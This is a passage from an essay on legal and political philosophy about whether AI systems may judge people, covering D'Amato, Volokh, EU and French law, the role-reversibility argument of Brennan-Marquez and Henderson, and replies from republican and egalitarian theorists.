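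D'Amato also warned that the law would stop developing unless legislators or the highest court stepped in, and that litigants might find the process dehumanizing once computers decided the merits of cases. He conceded that Weizenbaum might be right that a machine without empathy would reach bizarre results. He therefore proposed starting with procedural questions, such as which court should hear a case or which state's law applies. He thought the public would prefer cheap and prompt decisions on these questions to correct ones.

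He considered criminal cases the worst place to start. Resistance would be extremely high, "rational or not". Juries sometimes acquit a guilty person because they think a conviction would be wrong, and a computer that had to follow the law could never do that. He also thought that when someone is on trial for his life, a right decision always seems better than a cheap or quick one.

None of these reasons depends on whether anyone could judge the computer. D'Amato's starting point even counts against the reciprocity requirement. If the danger in being judged is that one person has power over another, a computer judge seems better than a human one, because the burglar would be no one's subordinate. But D'Amato's computer would take its patterns from the decisions of earlier judges. He said that it would have no biases unless someone programmed them in, but a regression on biased decisions would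 build in those biases. The burglar would still be subject to the earlier judges, who had left the bench and could no longer hear him.

### The Chief Justice is a robot

Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, ask whether a machine can be bound by law in the way a judge is. In their story, kidnappers injure the Chief Justice of the United States while he attends a conference at the House of Lords, and the London surgeons who operate on him discover that he is a machine. A robotics company had got the machine into Harvard Law School with an embellished application, then left it to develop alone, with no programmed politics. Kerr and Mathen ask whether it matters that this machine wrote and took part in landmark decisions.

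Their doubts draw on the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined someone who watches a street and learns that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. This observer can predict the traffic but misses what the light means to the drivers, who treat it as a reason to stop, criticize those who don't, and accept that criticism is justified when they fail to stop themselves. Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. Webber (2012) describes it as the view of participants in "the community of persons whose rules they are". Hart thought that ordinary people might obey the law only out of fear, but that a legal system needs officials, above all judges, who take the internal point of view towards the rules that identify what the law is.

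Kerr and Mathen doubt that a machine could follow rules. In a passage that Volokh (2019) quotes in *Chief Justice Robots*, they argue that people learn to follow rules by taking part in social practices, and that an AI judge would have had no childhood or adolescence in which to learn this way. Following a rule also means giving it normative weight, so that breaking it counts as a mistake and not just as something unusual. They have a similar doubt about the oath of office, because they think that a robot programmed to believe it is human cannot have the moral intent that a promise requires. Finally, they are sceptical that a machine could justify its decisions, because they hold that a judge who does so must be a member of the community concerned.

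This last argument rests on the membership ground. It is the closest these early writers came to the reciprocity requirement, but Hart's theory does not establish that requirement. The rules that bind a judge as a judge tell her what counts as law and how to apply it, and they differ from the rules she applies to the accused. A judge who has never been to sea can convict a ship's captain under a law that applies only to captains. A machine might likewise be bound by the rules of judging without being subject to the law of burglary. Hart's theory gives some support to the weaker requirement of answerability. If taking the internal point of view includes accepting justified criticism, a judge that could not recognize any criticism as justified would lack that point of view.

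Hart's condition may also be easier to meet than Kerr and Mathen suggest, because he allowed that people can accept legal rules out of habit or self-interest, without moral conviction. The robot Chief Justice had no childhood, but it had spent decades among lawyers, and until the operation everyone took it for a person who could go to prison. Its colleagues had seen no sign that it lacked the internal point of view. Jack Balkin, a law professor, commented on the paper at a conference in Miami. He writes in *John Roberts* (2014) that he argued for "a canon of avoidance", by which judges leave a constitutional question undecided if they can.

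### Judging the opinion without its author

Eugene Volokh, another American law professor, thought that people should accept a good opinion whoever or whatever wrote it, and that nobody needed to settle what was going on inside the machine. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* reported his view in November 2018, shortly before his article appeared.

Volokh proposed a test in which a program and, say, ten average human judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts would read them without knowing which came from the program. If the program's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's, it would be good enough to be a judge. He imagined two such programs. Judge Hal applies the legal rules its designers programmed into it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents, which hardly looks like following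 rules. Volokh would still appoint Robby if its opinions were more persuasive. He applied the same reasoning to compassion, arguing that people need compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges. Others still wanted rulings to be made for the right reasons, and Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), later argued for this view using the example of a Martian judge who predicts rulings from physics.

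Kerr told Axios that "the process is the point of the exercise". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans, but would not have known decades later that it had misjudged. Read as a claim that machines can only repeat old law, this is out of date. It is more interesting as a point about accountability, because a judge that can never see its own error cannot properly answer for it. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who wrote the decision, never admitted his error either, but people could blame him for failing to do so.

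For the burglar, the more important limit of Volokh's test is that a panel reading opinions without knowing who wrote them cannot tell whether an author had standing, just as nobody can tell from an anonymous letter condemning theft whether a thief wrote it. Volokh asks how anyone could sensibly say that a judge keeps persuading them and is still bad at judging. A defender of the reciprocity requirement can agree that such a judge is good at judging and still object that the judge lacks standing.

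Volokh mentions the belief that human dignity requires fellow humans to hear people's claims, but he treats it as a matter of public acceptance. He suggests that the unease might fade, as it did with life insurance and in vitro fertilization. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that the belief is false. Calo told Axios that being heard by humans is a necessary part of justice, but he didn't explain there why it has to be humans. Volokh's plan leaves time to debate the belief, because he would begin with businesses that agree to AI arbitration, long before the public is willing to make criminal defendants accept an AI judge.

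### French and European law

Soon after D'Amato's article, France's data-protection law of January 1978 forbade courts to base a decision involving an assessment of human conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile as long as it was not their only basis. The ban for courts remains in French law in amended form. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a broader right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, and a separate directive covers criminal justice. The EU AI Act of 2024 does not ban AI from courts, but it classes systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Under a recital,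 which guides how courts read the Act but is not binding, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for such systems until as late as December 2027.

None of these laws gives reciprocity as its reason. The French law of 1978 began by stating that computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Its rule for courts limits what a decision can be based on, not who makes it. A human judge who convicted the burglar on the strength of a personality profile would break the rule, while a machine that considered only the fingerprints and the pawnbroker's evidence might not. The AI Act's recital appeals to democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and mentions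 the risks of bias, error and opacity. An accurate and unbiased machine that explained its decisions would avoid most of those risks, and the recital gives no reason why a human should still make the final decision. It also doesn't require that human to be the defendant's peer, so a judge with complete immunity from prosecution would qualify.

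## The role-reversibility argument of 2019

The recital in the EU AI Act reserves the final decision for a human but gives no reason. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, two American law professors, had already offered one in 2019. Their article opens in an imagined 2049, when machines judge more accurately and consistently than people. The usual argument for keeping humans involved is that they catch errors of interpretation, some of them disastrous, that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson found this argument plausible at the time but expected it to weaken as the technology improved, so they used the 2049 scene to ask what case for human judges would remain.

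"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" argues that, for certain judgments in a democracy, the person judging and the person judged should be people who could have been in each other's place. The paper calls this role-reversibility and holds that it matters even if it never makes a verdict more accurate.

### A condition that runs both ways

Role-reversibility means that those who judge should themselves be exposed to judgment, to its process as well as its effects, and that those who face judgment should be able to judge.

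For the burglar, the process starts long before prison, with an arrest at home, a night in a cell and months of waiting for a trial at which strangers will discuss his character. An acquitted defendant goes through all of this too. A judge with complete immunity from prosecution would escape both the process and the effects. A judge whose friends in government would always pardon her would face only the process, and so would a machine that could stand trial but had nothing to lose.

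The second half of the condition requires that the burglar could have been on the jury. This goes further than the reciprocity requirement, which requires only that others could judge the judge. The trials of children, non-citizens and former prisoners can therefore satisfy the first half and still fail the second. The former prisoner is the hardest case because the state barred him from juries when it convicted him, which makes his next trial less reversible. Anyone who accepts the second half has a reason to let former prisoners serve on juries again.

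### How little separates the two roles

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat reversibility as a matter of degree. The fewer contingencies, or accidents of circumstance, that separate the person judging from the person judged, the more reversible their roles are.

A juror and the burglar could fairly easily have been in each other's roles. She is on the jury because her name was drawn at random and she has not been accused of anything. If his name had been drawn instead and the police had come to her door, rightly or by mistake, he might now be listening to the evidence against her.

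A career judge and a burglar can easily reverse roles in only one direction. She could face a burglary charge about as easily as the juror could, but he could have had her job only if he had studied law, practised it for years and won an appointment.

Only one contingency, who their parents were, separates a hereditary lord from a tenant he tries. If the measure were a simple count of contingencies, the lord would do better than the career judge. That can't be right, because the tenant could not have studied or worked his way into a different birth. The measure therefore has to depend on both the number of contingencies and how easily each could have gone the other way. It would then also count against a legal profession that hardly anyone from a poor family manages to enter.

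As the law stands, a machine cannot be a defendant, so a burglar and the machine judging him could never have swapped roles. Career judges are far from perfectly reversible, but a machine is not reversible at all, which is how someone can tolerate career judges and still object to a machine. But the burglar could hardly have become either a judge or a machine, so the contrast between them rests almost entirely on the fact that a judge could be put on trial.

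### From luck to self-rule

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want judges to be able to think "there but for the grace of God go I" about the accused, recognising that the same misfortune could have been their own. A juror who thinks this may take the decision more seriously, because she considers how it looks to the accused. The reluctance of some juries to convict fellow motorists suggests that the thought does not always improve a verdict. But the argument doesn't depend on this psychological effect, since it mainly concerns what the judge and the accused can truthfully think about the decision.

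The juror should be able to see the verdict as applying constraints "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and the burglar should be able to see judgment as a process that "we" carry out ourselves. Each should be able to think of the other as someone who happens to be in that role this time. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that citizens of a democracy are collectively responsible for judgment, so they do not wait in awe for an oracle to pronounce it.

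Each thought depends on a different half of the condition. The juror can say "ourselves" because the law of burglary also binds her, and the burglar can say "we" because he could have been a juror. If a machine decides the case, it cannot count itself among the people bound by the law, and the burglar cannot see it as a fellow citizen taking a turn. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect the idea with mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* and call this a "deontic reason" for human judgment, meaning that it holds even where machines would produce better results.

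The step from luck to self-rule needs more than reversibility. Suppose an occupying army imposes a curfew on a village and makes the villagers try one another for breaking it, with three judges drawn by lot each week. Anyone who judges this week may be on trial the next, so the roles are almost perfectly reversible. But the villagers had no say in the curfew, and nobody would call this self-government. Reversible judgment can be self-rule only if the people also have a say in the rules, which would explain why Brennan-Marquez and Henderson limit their claim to democracies.

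The argument also depends on the converse, that a people without reversible judges governs itself less fully. That is harder to show, because a people might govern itself entirely through the laws it makes.

### People make the rules and machines apply them

Citizens could keep making the law themselves and leave machines to apply it. An elected Parliament passed the Theft Act, and a machine that accurately applies it carries out Parliament's decision. The burglar could still think he is answering to constraints he helped impose.

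Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reply that if people still govern themselves when they authorise machines to apply their rules, they would also govern themselves if they authorised machines to make the rules. They argue that the second arrangement plainly isn't self-rule, so the first can't be either.

Some defenders of automation accept part of what this reply treats as absurd. *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a 2017 essay by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr in The Regulatory Review, suggests that algorithms could decide individual claims, such as applications for benefits or licences, and in certain cases could choose which of many possible rules a government agency writes into law. Anyone who agrees will not find the comparison embarrassing. But choosing a rule for an agency is a much smaller step than replacing a parliament, so the reply still works against people who want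 citizens to keep the main work of lawmaking.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) is a more serious obstacle, because Rousseau cared as much about self-rule as anyone. In the Standard Ebooks English text, he says that subjects who submit only to general agreements of the right kind "obey no one but their own will". But he also says that the sovereign, which for him is the whole people, has no competence to decide a question about a particular person. In the next chapter he applies this to condemning a criminal, which he calls a right the sovereign can confer but not exercise. For Rousseau, then, making the law is different in kind from applying it, and the people must make the law itself but leave others to apply it. If he is right, letting a machine apply the law does not commit anyone to letting it make the law.

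Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could object to the rest of Rousseau's chapter, where he says that a criminal's trial and judgment prove he has broken the social treaty and is no longer a member of the state. Rousseau concludes that the state may exile him or put him to death as an enemy. A burglar whom the court regards as an enemy can hardly think that "we" are judging him. Kant avoided this problem by having the people judge themselves through a jury, which keeps the accused among the "we". But someone who favours AI judges can accept Rousseau's distinction between making and applying the law without treating burglars as enemies.

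Machines already apply some rules, and *Rule by Automation*, by Sparks and Jayaram, gives the example of red-light cameras. Drivers complain about the fines, but few would say that a town governs itself less because it installed the cameras. They would probably feel differently about a machine that decided what the traffic laws should be. People seem to distinguish between making rules and applying them, at least when the rules are simple.

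Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that they are concerned only with certain judgments, and a camera hardly judges at all. This reply is much stronger where the rule leaves something open. When the burglar pleads that someone threatened to hurt his daughter, the test in English law is, among other things, whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done as he did. No statute defines how firm that is, so whoever decides has to fill in part of the rule for this man after the event. A machine that did this would be making a little law, so the comparison with a machine legislature is fair. The comparison is much less fair when the machine only matches fingerprints. The reply therefore gives a reason to keep machines out of the evaluative part of a trial, but not the rest. If existing law already settled every case, as D'Amato assumes, there would be no evaluative part to protect.

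### A reading of the jury

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. They say that role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it. They do not claim, at least in any strong sense, that it explains why juries began. That claim would be hard to defend if Devlin was right that nobody designed the jury.

The reading fits today's jury fairly well, because jurors are chosen at random, decide one case and return to their ordinary lives, but it fits past juries less well. The political theorist Schwartzberg, in *Democracy, judgment, and juries*, notes that until the 1960s American juries consisted mostly of "key men", members of the local elite whom officials thought superior in intellect and morals. Most defendants could not realistically have changed places with them.

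Schwartzberg also doubts that the jury is a democratic institution at all. If it is, she argues, it must be because of its core activity, judging guilt or innocence, and not because of by-products such as educating jurors. But that activity aims at the truth, whereas few people think a legislature should set aside preferences and interests and aim only at truth. If a verdict were purely a finding of fact, it would be hard to see why a people should make it for itself. A verdict that also condemns a man, or decides how much courage to expect from a frightened father, looks more like something a people could decide for itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's reading therefore depends on the verdict being more than a finding of fact.

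Schwartzberg, drawing on the legal historian James Whitman, recounts a history in which the motive was almost opposite to theirs. Medieval judges believed that taking part in bloody punishments put them in moral danger. On the Continent, a judge could protect himself by ruling only on the evidence presented in court and ignoring what he knew privately, because the death was then attributed to the law rather than to him. Some theologians thought he had to do this even if it meant convicting someone innocent. English jurors had fewer ways to protect themselves, and Schwartzberg calls the requirement of a unanimous verdict a "moral comfort device" that let them avoid full responsibility.

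Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want the person who judges to feel the weight of the decision, but these judges and jurors looked for ways to feel it less. An AI judge could offer more comfort than any medieval device, because no human would have to decide to send someone to prison.

### Prosecutors, defence lawyers and innocent defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not settle which decisions need to be role-reversible, and they accept that other considerations can outweigh reversibility. In a draft of the article, they wrote that there must be an aspect of role-reversibility "to judgment", and they changed this to "to certain judgments" in the published version.

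Henderson's *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?* (2019) applies the idea to prosecutors and defence lawyers. He assumes machines with artificial general intelligence, at least as intelligent as humans in every area of thought. He sees no reason in democratic theory why a defence lawyer should be human, because the lawyer serves only the client. Many American defendants have lawyers with impossible workloads, and Henderson is excited by the prospect of large numbers of capable machines defending them.

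Prosecutors are different because they also judge. They choose whom to charge, and American courts rarely review a decision not to prosecute. A human jury may later acquit someone who is charged, but Henderson thinks that people need protection from the prosecution itself and not only from a bad result. He suggests requiring a human and a machine to agree before anyone is charged, or letting the human decide but requiring a public explanation for any decision that goes against the machine's advice. He ends by suggesting, very tentatively, that the gains from machine prosecutors might justify the loss of reversibility.

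Henderson still wants a judge or jury that is human, or at least role-reversible, to make the final decision. But if accuracy can outweigh reversibility for prosecutors, it might do so for juries too. Suppose that juries convict twenty of every thousand innocent defendants, and that an AI judge would convict one. Keeping juries would then mean convicting nineteen more innocent people so that everyone's verdict could be an act of self-rule. Those nineteen might find little consolation in knowing that they could have been on the jury.

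If the jury and the machine are equally accurate, as in the case of the two courts and the burglary, reversibility has to be weighed against little besides cost and speed. The argument is therefore most persuasive when the machine is no better than a jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have to say how many mistakes self-rule is worth in their own scene from 2049, where the machines are better. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, also questions whether reversibility is worth anything in itself, arguing that it serves further ends which AI judges might achieve in other ways.

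Existing courts may fail the test too, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson acknowledge. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, often after a bargain with a prosecutor, so no jury considers those cases. The defendant is often poor, and the prosecutor is a professional whose job the defendant had little chance of getting. If role-reversibility is a reason to keep machines out of court, it is also a reason to change how people become prosecutors and judges. Someone who objects to machines in court but accepts plea bargains probably objects for a different reason.

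### Robot defendants

The argument gives no special importance to being human. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. Henderson is impatient with people who prefer human decisions simply because humans make them. He accuses another law professor, Milan Markovic, of something like speciesism for assuming that machines could never stand up to an unethical client or help a client work out what he wants.

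Henderson adds that robots would have to be jurors and defendants "interchangeably". This seems to rule out a separate court in which robots try only other robots, as the House of Lords once tried peers. It also would not be enough for some robots to face charges if the one hearing the burglar's case never could, because the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" is about the judge's own luck.

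The machine would have to be capable of that thought, so Henderson also includes consciousness in what he means by general intelligence. Machines would need whatever human consciousness turns out to be, even if it is only a fiction that people tell themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that they will get it. He is less willing to say whether they could be defendants. Criminal law usually looks for a guilty act and a guilty mind, and he thinks these ideas, which developed around human beings, might be unworkable for a very different kind of intelligence. He says people cannot work out the criminal law for that intelligence until they know what form it takes.

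The law professor Frank Pasquale endorsed Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's article before its publication, in a May 2019 review for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work. He called role-reversibility a basic principle of democratic accountability and asked why anyone would keep trying to develop AI judges if they violate it. He was also unsurprised that authoritarian legal systems, which place the authorities above the people they judge, are among the keenest on automated judgments of guilt.

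But Pasquale relies on the understanding ground, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson rely mainly on exposure and authorship. He says that courts owe people a hearing before someone who can understand and experience, "on a visceral level", the boredom and violence of prison or the shame of being held liable for drunk driving. In his view emotion depends on having a body, so a robot that looked remorseful on its way to jail would only be simulating remorse. Pasquale also cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that whoever decides a case must hear it. That counts against a court where humans gather the evidence and a machine decides, but not against a machine that hears the burglar itself.

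The difference matters most if robots ever become defendants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would then be willing to let robots judge, but Pasquale would have no reason to change his mind if he thought that punishing robots was only a performance. The draft he reviewed was closer to his view than the published article, because in it jurors respond to the act of judgment "as humans, not as officials". This became "as citizens" in the final version. The new wording suits the argument better, since a foreign visitor is as human as any juror but has no share in the self-rule that a verdict is supposed to express.

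## Replies from equality and democracy, 2021 to 2024

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think democracy loses something when a judge could never be a defendant. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) suggest it may also gain something. Like D'Amato in 1977, they hope machines can bring people closer to the rule of law rather than the rule of persons, in which case the safest judge may be one who is nobody's peer.

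They use "rule by automation" to mean any automated process, simple or complicated, that replaces human discretion in applying the law. They base their case for it on two theories, one about freedom and one about equality. In both theories, certain relationships between people are objectionable.

### No master and no superior

The theory of freedom comes from Philip Pettit, who revived the Roman republican idea that a free person has no master. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which means living under someone's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. People free of domination can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

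Laws protect people from domination, but someone has to apply them. If a judge can sentence a burglar to between one and three years, his sentence depends partly on her will, and he has reason to act humble in front of her. Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable if citizens have an equal say in the law, the law rests on reasons everyone can accept, there are good grounds for trusting the judge, and the burglar can contest her decision. A harsh result is then just "tough luck". In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of people who learn that the state will build a prison in their backyard. This is tough luck if they have good reason to think the decision did not depend on anyone's hostility towards them.

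Sparks and Jayaram think discretion is still a problem under these conditions. Suppose the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Citizens may have chosen that standard on equal terms and may be able to complain afterwards, but an officer still decides whether to search a particular man. Her good intentions do not solve the problem, because the slave's master had good intentions too. They argue that a machine has no will for anyone to depend on, so the burglar's sentence could not vary with its mood or with how humble he looked.

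The theory of equality comes from Niko Kolodny, who in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022) traces many political complaints to a claim against being inferior to "another natural individual". On this view, the state is a problem because it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", a line of his quoted in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp 2023). Kolodny had also written favourably of old laws, since nobody can be the social inferior of the dead people who made them. Sparks and Jayaram think a machine that heard cases could bring the same benefit to the courtroom.

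According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks officials can hold power without being anyone's superiors if, among other things, their decisions also apply to themselves and they have to answer to ordinary citizens. These conditions sound much like the reciprocity requirement, but in Kolodny's theory they remedy a problem that only people can cause. A machine would not need to meet them, because nobody could be its social inferior.

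This is a good answer to the worry that a judge who faces no judgment will dominate everyone else. It does less to show that a machine may condemn, because not dominating people doesn't give a judge standing to blame them. If a pair of dice always landed on the right verdict, they wouldn't dominate or outrank anyone, but nobody would say that they had called a burglar to account.

### Who controls the machine

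A machine that has no will of its own can still carry out a person's will. For example, a justice minister who wanted more burglars in prison could commission a machine designed with that priority, and a burglar judged by it would then be subject to the minister.

Sparks and Jayaram reply that even this would be better than being subject to an official's fresh decision in every case. They cite Frank Lovett, another republican, who argues that people under unfair rules still gain when the rules are public, because they know where they stand and need not curry favour. But they accept that most republicans would want more. They therefore say that the people's representatives should choose the machine, that citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and that it should consider only factors everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm that met none of these conditions would carry out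 the bankers' wishes. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican theory to the dangers of AI, notes this concession that algorithms can make domination worse.

The comparison with public rules works only if the machine stays the same from one case to the next. Parliament has to vote in public to change the Theft Act, but an engineer might be able to change a machine overnight. Pettit's recent paper offers a useful test here, although he does not discuss AI. He distinguishes between the possibility that someone might come to have power over you and the power that someone already has. Hackers might one day take over the court's machine, but that possibility does not mean they dominate the burglar now. An official who knows that he can alter the machine before Thursday's hearing does dominate him, even if the official never touches it. (If the official didn't know he had access, Pettit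 would say that he did not yet have the power.)

Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, is optimistic about equal treatment but worried about government control of the courts. Winter cites an algorithm for bail decisions that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, using it instead of judges could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. It could also have reduced crime while narrowing racial disparities. Although the algorithm makes predictions about defendants and doesn't pass verdicts on them, these results show why someone who cares about equality might welcome machines. Winter sees a greater long-term danger in the threat to judicial independence, because a government could corrupt a single machine that hears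 every case more easily than a thousand individual judges.

The gain in freedom therefore depends on who can change the machine and who can stop them from changing it. A legislature could divide that power among several bodies, as constitutions divide other powers. But the people in those bodies would again exercise discretion, though over the machine in general rather than the individual burglar.

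### Humans for some and machines for others

Some republicans deny that domination requires a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but Gädeke argues that the men are not dominated, because the law would effectively punish an attack on them. She argues that the women are dominated by their lower social standing, whether or not there is a mugger in the park. Pettit, by contrast, thinks a mugger with a passing opportunity can dominate his victim. If Gädeke is right, a court system could dominate people through the rank it assigned them, even if human wills were removed from it.

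Sparks and Jayaram answer that a machine can help here too, since it never interprets a rule in bad faith and engineers can restrict it to acceptable factors. This addresses inequality in the machine's decisions but not in who has to face them. Levesque (2024), in *Analog Privilege*, argues that elites can often avoid automated systems and deal with human beings, who see them in all their complexity. One parent involved with child welfare services described a system that flagged poor families for possible mistreatment when they sought publicly funded mental health care. It did not pick up richer families who paid private therapists to treat the same conditions.

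Courts could become unequal in the same way. If the burglar had to be judged by the machine while a banker's lawyers could get her a human judge, he would have a complaint even if the machine was more accurate. The arrangement would imply that his case was not worth a person's time, and it would resemble the lords' old privilege of trial in their own House. But his complaint is about having two kinds of court. If the machine judged the banker too, the inequality would also disappear, so the complaint gives no reason to prefer human judges.

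### Rulers chosen in childhood

Sparks and Jayaram admit that most people would feel deeply uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence was perfectly just. They consider whether role-reversibility explains this unease, and test it with an imagined society that picks some of its children at random to rule for life, with wide discretion in interpreting the law. Any citizen could have been a ruler, so a ruler can look at the man in front of her and truthfully think "there but for the grace of God go I". Sparks and Jayaram would still find it hard to see her decisions as the outcome of democracy.

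In the imagined society, chance decided everything once and left nobody any influence afterwards. The lottery does not seem to be the problem. Jakobi (2019) argues in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* that an equal chance of selection by lot is just as egalitarian as an equal vote. An election would not necessarily help either. Sharp points out that someone who helped to elect an absolute monarch would not be the monarch's social equal, and he reads Kolodny as requiring that citizens' influence continue after the election.

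Kai Spiekermann, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, argues that the losers of a lottery are owed more than equal chances. Someone should also be able to tell them truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. A ruler chosen by lottery for life can say this to a man of fifty who lost the draw when he was six. This gives him a reason to accept that he is not a ruler, but hardly a reason to accept what she has just decided about him.

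Sparks and Jayaram expect Brennan-Marquez and Henderson to reply that reversibility comes in degrees, so a society where people move in and out of power has more of it than one where they never do. Sparks and Jayaram answer that the objection to machines would then also count against much of the law that humans administer, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have already accepted in the case of plea bargains.

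The example of the lifetime rulers narrows Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument but does not defeat it. It shows that the mere possibility of having changed places is not enough to make a judgment democratic, not that this possibility is unnecessary. They could add that the roles must stay open, and a machine would still fail their test.

### Four ways of changing places

Sparks and Jayaram distinguish four kinds of reversal. In *actual* reversal, those who decide are later subject to decisions of the same sort, as in Aristotle's idea of ruling and being ruled in turn. This gives them a selfish reason not to be harsh. *Possible* reversal, the kind that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend, requires only that the judge and the person judged could have been in each other's place. In *evaluative* reversal, the person judged can assess the judge in return, for instance by criticizing the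 decision. In *moral-evaluative* reversal, the person judged can also direct reactive attitudes such as blame and resentment at the judge, who is open to feeling their force.

A juror, a career judge, a lifetime ruler and a machine do very differently on these four tests:

| | Actual | Possible | Evaluative | Moral-evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Juror** | Partly: she returns to ordinary life under the same law, but may never face a charge | Yes | Partly: anyone can criticize the verdict, but she gives no reasons for it | Yes, though the burglar may never learn how she voted |
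| **Career judge** | Rarely: the law binds her, but she usually stays on the bench | Partly: she could have been a defendant more easily than he could have been a judge | Yes: she gives reasons, and he can appeal | Yes |
| **Randomly picked lifetime ruler** | No: she never gives up her role | Yes, but only through one draw long ago | Only if her subjects may criticize her | Only if her subjects may blame her and she cares what they think |
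| **Machine** | No | No | Yes, if people can examine and contest its decisions | No, unless it has something like a will |

Sparks and Jayaram think the fourth kind may be what people miss in a machine. They compare its absence to a marriage in which both partners have equal influence, can contest decisions and rely on reasons that each accepts, but neither is ever ready to resent the other or be hurt by the other's resentment. Such a marriage seems to lack something essential. A similar case in public life is the clerk who was only following the rules. People can complain about the clerk's decision, but they have nobody to blame. With a machine, they could blame the designer, but the designer was far from the case and may honestly say that nobody could have foreseen it.

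They do not insist on this. They write that society "isn't like a marriage" and that it may be enough that people can criticize a machine. That is probably enough for a parking fine. But finding the burglar guilty means blaming him, so he has more reason to want a judge he can blame back.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson prefer the juror because her role was open to anyone, but they may be wrong if moral-evaluative reversal is what matters. The burglar can direct his resentment much more easily at a judge who has signed her reasons than at one of twelve people who voted in secret. So career judges, who look like a compromise in the 2019 argument, do rather well by this standard.

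The fourth test also poses a problem for the case in favour of machines. Sparks and Jayaram say in a footnote that people might sensibly blame a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but they set this aside as a remote possibility. Such a machine would pass the test but lose the advantage their argument began with, because something with a will can dominate. Pettit's account of agency makes this problem more pressing. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. A red-light camera hardly qualifies, but an AI judge that decided which witnesses to question and what to ask them might. A machine may therefore be unable to offer both benefits, because having less of a will makes it safer as a ruler but also makes it less sensible to blame.

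### A rule for dividing a cake

Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi replied to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson in 2023, in the journal that had published their article. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that democratic government needs role-reversibility as long as the judges are human, but calls reversibility a formal ideal that serves substantive ends and argues that AI judges might achieve those ends without it.

The rule that whoever cuts a cake must take the last slice is a simple example of a formal ideal. It makes people cut fairly, because they will get the smallest slice if they don't. A machine that always cut equal slices would not need to take the last slice, or any slice. Complaining that the machine had broken the rule would miss the rule's purpose. Ebrahimi Afrouzi draws the general lesson that formal and substantive ideals are usually met together, but a new technology can meet one without the other,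 so people should examine each separately.

Whether this reply defeats the 2019 argument depends on the purpose of reversibility. If it is to restrain judges who might otherwise be cruel or careless, the reply succeeds where the machine is accurate and its owners are not cruel, because exposure is then not needed as a safeguard. This also explains why Kolodny could require officials to live under their own decisions without requiring the same of a machine.

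Self-rule is harder to separate from reversibility. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that taking turns to judge is part of self-rule, not just a means to it. A machine can win a chess tournament on a woman's behalf, but she will not have played in it. If judging is like that, no machine could achieve self-rule by other means. If judging is only a means, citizens could govern themselves by choosing the machine, setting its rules and correcting its mistakes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply would then defeat the argument completely, but it needs an account of self-rule on which this control is enough. Such an account could start from Rousseau's distinction between making the law and applying it.

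### The Martian on the bench

In 2024 Afrouzi published a different argument, against AI judges. It borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of Martians who understand physics so well that they can predict everything people do. One of them becomes a judge. Asked to decide whether Tom owes Chris ten shillings, the Martian works out from the positions of particles what a human judge would have printed, and issues the same ruling. The title calls him "Thurgood Martian", presumably after the Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall.

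The imaginary Martian judge rules correctly, but if Tom asks why he should pay, it can only tell him about particles. Afrouzi thinks Tom could then walk away "with a chuckle", because he asked for a justification and got a cause. A second imaginary judge, the syntax monster, predicts rulings from patterns in earlier texts and has the same problem. This would not matter for market forecasts, which economists also base on causes and correlations, but a legal judgment should rest on reasons that at least try to justify it. Afrouzi argues that AI works by correlation, so any reasons printed in its judgment would not be its basis for deciding.

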